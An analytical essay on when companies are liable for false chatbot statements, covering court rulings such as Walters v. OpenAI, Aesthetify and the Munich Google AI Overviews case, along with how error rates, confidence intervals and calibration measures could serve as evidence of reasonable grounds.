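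Under a reverse onus, OpenAI's other evidence would have hurt it. The ChatGPT version Riehl used had no internet connection and limited knowledge of events after 2021, so any summary it produced of a 2023 document from a link alone had to be mostly invented. In the real case, these facts helped OpenAI because they made it unreasonable for Riehl to believe the output. But they would also show that OpenAI had no grounds for the statement. Its position would resemble that of the barge owners in *Howard Marine*, whose own files contradicted what their manager said.

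OpenAI also pointed out that Riehl and Walters entered the same prompts the next day and could not reproduce the error. This is weak evidence of reliability, because if the error came up 30% of the time and each man tried once, both would miss it about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

OpenAI would still have won, because Riehl did not believe the statement and Walters lost nothing by it. American constitutional law also requires public figures to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, so a legislature could hardly reverse the burden in a case like this one. The weakness of the record would have mattered more if ChatGPT had made the same statement about a private person to an employer who believed it.

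### The specialists who were not specialists

In April 2025, the chatbot of Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments, told a questioner that the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a qualification neither had. In reply to two further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claims. The law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct.

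Aesthetify admitted that the answers were false, so the association had little left to prove. To show that it had taken care, the company said a contractor had built the bot and trained it only on Aesthetify's own web pages and FAQs, which contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. The association replied that it could not know whether this was true. The judges did not need to decide, because the law on misleading commercial conduct did not require them to find a lack of care.

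The court added that Aesthetify would lose even if care did matter. People choosing a cosmetic doctor obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and Aesthetify itself advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it employed. Health care companies must also meet particularly strict standards. A careful company would therefore have foreseen both the question and the possibility of a hallucinated answer. After the association complained, Aesthetify stopped the false answers by telling the bot to reply neutrally to questions about specialist titles and by adding a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist". The court concluded from this that Aesthetify could easily have done the same before launch.

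This is the most useful guidance in these cases on what a company would have to show. Accurate source documents were not enough, because a model can produce a false answer from them. The company should also have thought of the obvious questions and made sure that the bot answered them correctly. This reasoning relies partly on hindsight, since a filter is easy to write once someone knows which word to put in it. But the court said this question was easy to anticipate, and it did not decide whether a company would be liable for errors that users provoke with leading questions.

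The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Hamm ruling and *Moffatt* may show courts in effect holding companies strictly liable for what their website bots say. Strict liability fits the main ground of the Hamm ruling. It fits *Moffatt* less well, because an airline with evidence might have won, and it also fits less well with the Hamm court's alternative reasoning, which is about foresight and reasonable precautions. DLA Piper also describes California's AB 316 (2025), which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously but still lets them present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable.

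The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026.

### One AI summary, two burdens of proof

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted two publishing companies an interim injunction against Google. When someone searched for the publisher's shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". An AI-written summary above the results for that combined search said the shop was known for dubious practices and linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

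Google argued that it was only relaying content from other websites. The court disagreed because the summary had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It therefore held Google directly responsible, without requiring fault. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual.

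The burden of proof depended on how damaging the claim was. Google had to show that a claim was probably true if it could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, such as the claim that they kept demanding money from customers who had already paid. Google pointed to reviews by unknown users, which the court considered insufficient, and did not show that anyone, or even the AI system, had checked the claims. For the milder claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt-collection firm, the burden was on the publishers. They offered no evidence, and the court refused to ban the statement.

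The same judges reached opposite results on two claims because neither side had evidence and a different side bore the burden of proof on each. Google had to prove that the claim was true, which is harder than proving that it had reasonable grounds for it. Even an excellent test record would not have been a defence if the claim was false.

The court thought that Google could at least have checked the summary against the pages it was based on, though whether companies can do that for live answers is a difficult question. Google was also slow to react after the publishers complained on 2 February. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked the publishers for more information. The summary had changed by the time of the ruling, but the court saw no guarantee that the old claims would not return.

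The court accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave that argument little weight, partly because the summary came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. If other courts agree, companies will find it hard to argue that they believed what their models wrote.

Google told The Decoder that its summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the German court's finding that no linked page connected the publishers with the other companies. Google said in June that it intended to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

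### What Google had already been told

Robert Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made about him between August and October 2025. They allegedly included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. The Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case on 24 July (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). At this stage, the court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling makes no finding on whether Google took enough care. According to a later filing in the Superior Court of Gwinnett County (2025), Walters's case also got past this stage, in January 2024, but he went on to lose.

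In the Delaware case, Google relied on *Walters* and on its warnings to users. The judge replied that the Georgia court had decided *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence, including an expert report that nobody rebutted. The Delaware court did not yet know what Google's warnings said, how prominent they were or who had seen them.

Starbuck can also argue, as Walters could not, that the company had been warned. He says that he complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The earliest of the 22 statements dates from 14 August. The court has not seen the letters, but if they listed the same falsehoods, Google knew about them before its tools repeated them. Under a reasonable-grounds rule, such a letter could outweigh a very good average error rate, because it concerns the statement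 in dispute. People also complain about true statements, so a letter alone would not settle the matter, but the company would have to show that it had investigated the complaint and had a reason to reject it.

Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He says that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and being deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Claims Journal (2026) quotes the judge's view that it would be premature to rule out that the system can understand its own programming. The idea that it can will be hard to maintain at trial, because a chatbot does not normally have access to records of what it told other users, and Starbuck's whole case is that this one makes things up.

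### People who pass on what a model wrote

The July 2026 statement that Slaughter and May summarise came from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers whose views do not bind the courts. The Taskforce judges fault by looking at design, testing and deployment. Under that approach, Aesthetify's mistake was putting the bot online without dealing with an obvious question, though the claimant would still have to prove this.

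The taskforce also thinks that a person who merely passes on AI output may not be answerable for it. This seems fair to a receptionist who forwards a chatbot's answer and says where it came from, but it should not protect the company that runs the chatbot. Google made a similar argument in Munich and lost, because the false claims had no author other than Google.

Lawyers who file a model's output in court are responsible for it because they sign the document. In American federal courts, their signature certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge ordered two lawyers to explain why he should not punish them for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, which in practice meant justifying their trust in it. One of them, Steven Schwartz, said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. He had asked it whether one of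 the cases was real, and it had said yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help.

The High Court in London similarly said in *Ayinde* (2025) that freely available tools such as ChatGPT could not do reliable legal research and that lawyers must check the results against authoritative sources. In a case it heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred him to his regulator.

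These rulings support the broader argument that trusting a model is reasonable only with evidence about that particular tool on that particular task. A model can be very good at one task and bad at another that looks almost the same. Its wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, so a user cannot tell them apart just by reading them. The evidence must therefore come from tests on similar questions or from checking the answer itself. After his first session with ChatGPT, for example, Riehl could reasonably have concluded that it was good at summarising legal complaints. In his second, it invented a complaint because he had given it a link instead of the text.

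A source's reputation is a reason to trust it only for the kind of work that earned the reputation. People rely on calculators and reference books because of their general reputation, and Lord Denning thought that a barge owner could rely on Lloyd's Register. The register had earned its reputation by listing ships, which is what the barge owner used it for. ChatGPT's reputation for good prose is no reason to believe its citations. The same reasoning also works in favour of newer models. The High Court was judging the tools of mid-2025, and a lawyer with good test results for a later one should not lose merely because ChatGPT used to invent cases.

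A company can gather this evidence much more easily than its users can. It can test its chatbot on thousands of questions before launch, while a customer who asks one question about a fare sees only the answer and perhaps a warning below it.

### Whether a warning helps

In 2023, OpenAI warned in a notice below ChatGPT's text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The same notice appeared with true and false answers, so it gave no reason to believe any particular answer. If OpenAI had to prove its grounds for the statement about Walters, the notice would show only that the company knew such errors happened.

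A warning can still defeat a claim by making it unreasonable for the user to rely on the statement. Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act, for instance, a customer who read the warning, doubted the answer and checked it elsewhere could hardly say that the answer led them to sign the contract. This defence was unusually easy to apply to Riehl, because he had seen ChatGPT invent things before, he had a copy of the real complaint, and ChatGPT had just told him that it could not open the link.

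The German courts were much less receptive. Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they say. The Hamm court replied that general experience does not show this, that many consumers trust machines more than people, and that a company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. In Munich, Google argued that users could check the links. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have discovered the truth, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the sources.

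The point about usefulness is persuasive, because a company that offers a bot to save customers from searching cannot also expect them to search. The Hamm court's view of what consumers believe is more doubtful, because the judges cited no survey and people who use chatbots every day may well have learned to be careful. A company that relies on a warning should therefore present evidence of how its own users understood it, as OpenAI could with Riehl's testimony.

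A more specific warning helps users more. A customer who reads "This assistant cannot confirm refund terms" knows which answers to doubt. But the warning also shows that the company knew its bot was unreliable about refunds, and a court would then ask why the bot was answering refund questions at all. Aesthetify eventually stopped its bot from making the claim, which was better than adding a warning.

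## From an average error rate to one disputed statement

A company that tests its chatbot before launch learns how often the bot is wrong across many questions, but a customer who sues is disputing one answer. To prove reasonable grounds, the company has to show why results on other questions gave it reason to trust that answer.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts 5,000 questions to its health assistant and finds 100 errors, a rate of 2%. A different 5,000 questions would have given a slightly different rate, so a careful tester adds a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 tests out of 100. The usual formula is

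2% ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 5,000)

which gives about 1.6% to 2.4%. A customer then takes too much of a painkiller because the assistant told her she could, and her lawyer sorts the same answers by subject.

| Questions | Answers | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4,800 | 48 | 1% | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| Dosage | 200 | 52 | 26% | 20% to 32% |
| All | 5,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.6% to 2.4% |

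The assistant got about one dosage answer in four wrong. The average error rate is low only because dosage questions made up 4% of the test, and it gives no ground for trusting a dosage answer. The average in use may also fall outside the interval, which is valid only if customers ask the same mix of questions as the testers. If 30% of customers' questions are about doses, the assistant will be wrong 8.5% of the time (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 26%).

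A 74% chance of being right is plainly too low for a drug dose, even though the chain might reply that such an answer is more likely right than wrong. The balance of probabilities is the standard for deciding whether the company had reasonable grounds. It does not determine how reliable an answer must be before a reasonable company lets customers act on it.

### The reference class problem

The customer's question is a health question, a dosage question, a question about painkillers, and perhaps a question from someone who has already taken two tablets that day. Each of these groups may have a different error rate, and there is no mathematical rule for choosing the right one. This is called the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of statements whose error rate is used to judge a single statement. A narrower class resembles the disputed answer more closely but contains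 fewer test results. The narrowest class contains only the disputed answer, which was false, so its error rate is 100% and is useless for judging that answer.

Averages hide failures in real tests too. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which language models filled in a national heart registry from the records of 25 patients. The answers were 89.6% accurate overall. The models made no mistakes on 61 of the registry's questions, including date of birth and diabetes. But they were right only 12% of the time about why a patient had come to the catheterisation lab, and 20% of the time about when the patient had arrived. The easy questions applied to more patients, which raised the average. When every question counts equally, accuracy falls to 84.0%.

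The figures for single questions are rough because there were so few patients. If the models got five of 25 arrival times right, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 9% to 39%. Even the top of that range is far below the 89.6% average, so a company with these results could not use the average to defend a model's statement of an arrival time.

"Questions about drugs" is also too broad a class. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports average accuracy of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini on patients' questions about cancer drugs, such as what precautions to take. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 questions about doses of the painkillers acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen, and accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%. The two tests used different models and scoring,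 so their results are only loosely comparable, but the second task is also harder. A model must apply the limits on the label to what the person has already taken, and detect when the question leaves out something important. One model approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, because it checked the daily limit but not the limit for a single dose.

The type of error matters as well. For a customer who took too much, the relevant rate is how often a model wrongly approves prohibited doses. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini, had almost the same accuracy (53.0% and 54.3%), but Qwen2.5-14B wrongly approved 14.0% of prohibited doses and GPT-4o-mini wrongly approved 48.2%.

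A workable rule would be to use the narrowest class of statements that the company could have identified in advance and had reason to think differed from the rest. Any pharmacy knows that customers ask about doses and that wrong answers can hurt them. Similarly, the Hamm court thought Aesthetify should have foreseen questions about specialist titles. *Howard Marine* supports this approach, since the register's general reliability did not outweigh better evidence about the particular barges.

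Requiring the class to be identifiable in advance also protects the company. Suppose a claimant's lawyer divides 5,000 answers into 100 groups of 50, and the true error rate is 2% in every group. About two of the groups will still by chance have four or more errors, an error rate of at least 8%. Chance cannot explain the 52 errors in the pharmacy's 200 dosage answers, where a 2% rate would produce about four.

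### Error rates of legal research tools

Several teams have measured error rates in legal research, where tools commonly retrieve legal documents and have a model write an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested its tool and two from Thomson Reuters on just over 200 queries that spring. They registered the queries publicly beforehand, so they could not select the ones that went badly. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the queries.

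Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. An answer that linked to a real case but misdescribed it would therefore count as hallucinated, even though LexisNexis's promise about links could be literally true of it. Westlaw's tool had the highest hallucination rate, but it also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for LexisNexis's, and so had more chances to make a mistake.

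Error rates can differ greatly depending on whether one counts whole answers or individual claims. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight retrieval systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. One system built on GPT-5 hallucinated only 1.5% of its claims about data protection, but because its answers averaged about 18 claims each, 20% of them contained a hallucination. The rate per claim is the natural starting point in a dispute over one sentence, but the higher rate per answer applies to a customer who has to act on the whole answer.

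The same system's results also depended heavily on who wrote the questions. On the civil code, it hallucinated in 8% of its answers to the main set of questions, but in 34% of its answers to 71 questions that a legal expert wrote by hand. Das and colleagues emphasise that the GPT-based systems did better than the weakest model on both sets. That comparison helps in choosing a system, but a company that relied on the 8% figure would have badly underestimated how often a lawyer might see errors.

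*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of their references to laws in the same essays. A company defending a model's statement about a precedent could not rely on the lower error rate for laws.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested newer tools for comparing state laws on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. LexisNexis's tool changed 12 of 24 answers when the testers asked about three states at a time instead of all of them at once. Test results from one way of asking would therefore be weak evidence about an answer obtained the other way. The official answer key, compiled by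 government lawyers, also had gaps, and correcting them raised the measured accuracy of a third, academic tool from 83% to 92%.

Questions are especially risky when the available material doesn't contain the right answer. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) showed models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of five summaries described the case the passage cited. The best of six general-purpose language models was right 88% of the time. Demir then replaced the right summary with a wrong one in 1,670 items and added the option "none of these". The six models still picked a wrong summary in 38% to 86% of those items. Anysphere's bot had a similar problem when customers asked about a login policy that did not exist, so a high score on questions about real policies would have been a poor defence.

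### When a test finds no errors

The pharmacy chain now rebuilds its assistant, asks 200 new dosage questions and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of getting through n independent questions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

By the rule of three, after n independent trials with no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. For 200 questions, the bound is 1.5%. If the assistant answers 20,000 dosage questions a month, its perfect test result is compatible with up to 300 wrong answers a month.

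Testing before launch is therefore a weak defence against rare errors in a widely used system. To support a claim that the error rate is at most one in a million, the chain would need three million correct answers in a row, and someone would have to check them all.

The trials must also be independent, so repeating a question adds little evidence. Kousar and colleagues asked every question five times. One model, GPT-5.6-terra, gave its most common answer to a question 93.6% of the time on average, but that answer was right for only 54.8% of the questions. Forty questions asked five times each are therefore much closer to 40 trials than to 200, and the bound for 40 trials is 7.5%.

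*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that an AI system flagged all 206 patients who had a problem with their medication. The 95% interval for its detection rate was 98.2% to 100%, so it could miss almost 2% of such patients. (The rule of three gives 1.5% because it sets only an upper limit on the error rate, while the published interval has two sides.) The clinician who judged the cases could also see the system's output, which probably made the clinician more likely to agree with it.

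The system correctly identified both the problem and what to do about it in fewer than half of cases. The perfect score could therefore support the statement "this patient's medication needs attention", but not "this patient should stop taking this drug".

### Why courts distrust bare statistics

Even a good error rate for the right class is calculated from answers other than the disputed one. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that a document written by a model is a particular piece of writing, not a sample, so statistical methods do not apply to it. Williams contrasts this with software that searches a fixed set of documents for a lawsuit. Lawyers want to know what share of the relevant documents that software found, which a rate measures directly.

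Philosophers have long argued about a similar gap in court evidence. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of a bus accident. In the first, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, and courts readily accept such testimony. In the second, nobody saw whose bus it was, but Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will not usually hold the company liable on that evidence alone, although the probability is the same.

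In the gatecrasher case, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. A spectator picked at random is more likely than not a gatecrasher. But if that probability were enough to make him pay, the organisers could collect from all 1,000, including the 499 who had already paid.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) argues that people find the evidence in such cases inadequate because it lacks a causal connection to the disputed fact. In Thomson's example, a cab forces Mrs Smith off the road in a town where Red Cab runs six out of ten cabs. That proportion does not help explain why a red cab would have caused the accident, nor would the accident explain the proportion. But if a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way. Thomson calls such testimony individualized evidence and accepts that it may be less reliable than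 a statistic. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the paper, individualized evidence matters because a correct verdict should not be just luck.

Statistics can also be individualized evidence. Suppose a rejected job applicant alleges racial discrimination, and the employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population. Thomson counts that difference as individualized evidence because an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection.

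Enoch and colleagues instead begin with a lottery. Someone whose ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that it has lost until the result is out, but someone who reads the winning numbers in a newspaper does, even if the overall chance of a mistake is also one in a million. They explain the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same. Similarly, Blue Bus's market share would be 70% whoever owned the bus in the accident.

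They do not think the law should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They argue that courts should distrust statistics because relying on them affects people's incentives. In the gatecrasher case, for example, a spectator who will be liable whether or not he pays has less reason to buy a ticket.

### When the defendant offers the statistics

The objection is much weaker when a company uses an error rate to show that it had reasonable grounds. In the bus case, the court has to decide whose bus it was. Under the reasonable-grounds rule, the claimant has already shown that the answer was false, and the court asks what the company had reason to believe beforehand. The test results are themselves the company's grounds, provided they concern the right class.

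Enoch and colleagues accept that statistics can justify actions, such as avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a doubtful record. Letting a bot answer customers is also an action. Under American Bar Association guidance, which Williams describes, lawyers may similarly check a tool's output less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams is right that no error rate can establish that a particular answer is true, but a company deciding whether to use a bot needs to know how often its answers will be false.

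A test result also comes closer to meeting Thomson's condition than a market share does, because the same model and documents produced both the test answers and the disputed one. A market share lacks this connection because the other buses on the road did nothing to cause the accident. The connection is weaker if the company changed the model or the documents after the test.

Sensitivity is harder to satisfy. No defendant could meet a strict version, because the answer was false and the company relied on it anyway. A looser version is more useful, and requires only that the company had a safeguard that would probably have caught a false answer of this kind.

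Imagine two pharmacy chains whose assistants both send out wrong doses 1% of the time. The first sends whatever the model writes, while the second checks each dose against the drug's label and blocks any that don't match. The second has better grounds for each answer it sends, because whether it sends an answer depends partly on whether the answer is right. A model's confidence in each answer could help in the same way, if it were a good guide to accuracy. For legal claims, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes examining whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date, which is evidence about the statement itself.

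The argument about incentives also applies to defendants. If a low average error rate were enough, the pharmacy could strengthen its defence by adding easy questions to the test, without improving its dosage answers. Asking for the dosage error rate instead gives the pharmacy a reason to lower it.

### Reliable processes

Reliabilism, a theory associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A defendant needs a false belief to count as justified, and reliabilism allows this because a reliable process sometimes goes wrong. The theory also suits a company because a court can measure how often a process is right without asking what anyone was thinking.

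But it does not settle which process to measure. In the first pharmacy test, the assistant was 98% reliable at answering health questions and 74% reliable at answering dosage questions, and it was doing both when it answered the customer. Philosophers call this the generality problem, which is another form of the reference class problem.

The theory also differs from the legal rule on what the company must know. In the theory's simplest version, a believer needs no evidence that the process is reliable, so a chain that never tested its assistant would be justified in trusting it if the assistant happened to be right 99.9% of the time. That chain would lose under the legal rule, because it knew of no facts that supported its trust. A chain whose careful tests missed a serious fault by bad luck might have reasonable grounds under that rule for trusting an unreliable assistant.

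It is unclear how far a court should follow any philosophical theory here. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper that builds on the work on sensitivity, leaves open whether philosophers' accounts of such concepts carry over to their use in substantive law. A judge could still apply the reliabilist idea to the company's testing by asking whether tests of this kind usually reveal the faults that matter. The pharmacy's first test would do badly by that standard, because it included 200 dosage questions but nobody at the company looked at those results separately.

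## Calibration results

An error rate for dosage questions is an average over easy and hard questions. A company can have evidence more specific to the disputed answer if its system attaches a confidence to each answer, such as 95% for one dose and 70% for another. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% chance of rain.

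### Measuring calibration

Suppose the pharmacy chain tests its assistant on 1,000 questions, and the assistant gives each answer a confidence of either 95% or 70%.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 70% | 400 | 200 | 50% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Both of the assistant's points are below it, which means the assistant is overconfident.

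Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total number of answers. For the assistant, this gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. Real models give many different confidence levels, so testers have to sort them into bands, and the result depends on where they set the boundaries.

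The Brier score avoids bands by scoring each answer separately:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The assistant's Brier score is about 0.17, and lower is better. If it had stated 90% and 50%, it would have been perfectly calibrated but still scored 0.154, because the Brier score also penalises a model for not knowing the answer.

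A low ECE can hide overconfidence on one type of question. In the chain's first test, the assistant got 98% of all answers right but only 74% of dosage answers. If it had given every answer a confidence of 98%, its ECE would have been zero, even though it would have been overconfident by 24 points on doses. Because the confidence would have been the same for every answer, it would also have been useless for deciding which answers to doubt.

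Testers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings would score about 0.5. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and rated its chances on each. It then attempted the 87 that survived an audit. The AUROC was 0.714, so the ratings helped predict which conjectures it would settle, even though nobody had settled them before.

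All these measures depend on the answer key. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. With that many errors, a five-point calibration gap may come from the test rather than the model.

### Where the confidence comes from

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it computes as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read off the probability the model gives to each of the letters A to D. This works less well for sentences, because "You have 30 days to return it" and "The return period is 30 days" make the same claim but divide the probability between them. A low probability may therefore mean only that the claim can be worded in many ways. Companies that rent a model from a developer often cannot see these probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang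 and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any model, but the number is also generated text and may reflect how the question was worded. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), researchers showed models their own earlier answers, asked them to choose a confidence class from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and then asked them to either commit to the answer or abstain. The stated confidence was a better guide to whether a model would stand by its answer than to whether the answer was right.

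A company can also ask the same question many times and use the share of replies that agree as its confidence in the answer. If 18 out of 20 replies give the same dose, the confidence is 90%. Asking 20 times costs 20 times as much as asking once, and the method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. In the painkiller test by Kousar and colleagues, the agreement among GPT-5.6-terra's replies would have overstated its accuracy by almost 39 percentage points.

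These numbers don't have to be accurate at first, because a company can correct them using test results. The pharmacy chain now knows that its assistant's "70%" answers are right 50% of the time, so its software can treat "70%" as 50%. But if the chain has seen the table and doesn't correct the number, it can hardly claim in court that it believed the 70%.

### How well calibrated models have been

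*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues with finding in 2022 that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues reprint calibration charts that OpenAI published in 2023 for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The charts show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs.

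Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. If the model systematically gave its likelier sentences too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Post-training optimises for other goals, so the model can lose this calibration.

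But good calibration did not make those early models truthful. When a calibrated model guesses a birthday it has never seen, it gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365, so its guess is wrong about 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that never made such errors right after pretraining would have to be badly calibrated.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%, but underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. A company could therefore test its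 model on easy questions, find it underconfident, and release it even though it was overconfident on hard ones.

One of the six sets, LifeEval, isolates the effect of question difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was very well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.025 and an average confidence of 53.4%. Its guesses had a 53.8% chance of being close enough, and the best possible guesses would have reached only 56.8%. Claude Haiku 3 guessed about as well but stated 79.8% confidence on average, and its confidence hardly fell as the questions got harder.

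In the hardest version, where the guess had to be within a year, the models' stated chance of success was 34.2%, but they succeeded only 9.6% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model making the same guesses would have stated 9.6% and still been wrong about nine times out of ten. Showing that a model is well calibrated is therefore not a defence by itself. The court also needs to know how confident the model was in the disputed answer.

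ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from 2026, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some of these required careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others were almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random with 25% confidence earns a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105).

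ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration are different qualities, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That is thin evidence for a sound conclusion, since the two leading models' scores are identical to three decimal places and the Brier score partly measures accuracy anyway. The gap between Google's two models is more useful to a court. It shows that a company cannot borrow calibration results from another model, even one by the same developer.

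### From confidence to abstention

A company can have its bot decline to answer, or pass the question to a person, when its confidence falls below a set threshold. If the pharmacy chain's assistant answers only when it is at least 95% confident, it answers 600 of the 1,000 questions. It makes 60 errors instead of 260, which lowers its error rate from 26% to 10%. But 200 customers who would have received a right answer now get none.

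In testing, coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) treats low coverage as a failure only after also considering risk. Low risk should likewise be judged alongside coverage, because a model can reach zero risk by answering almost nothing.

Kalai and colleagues propose building the threshold into tests. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

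p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

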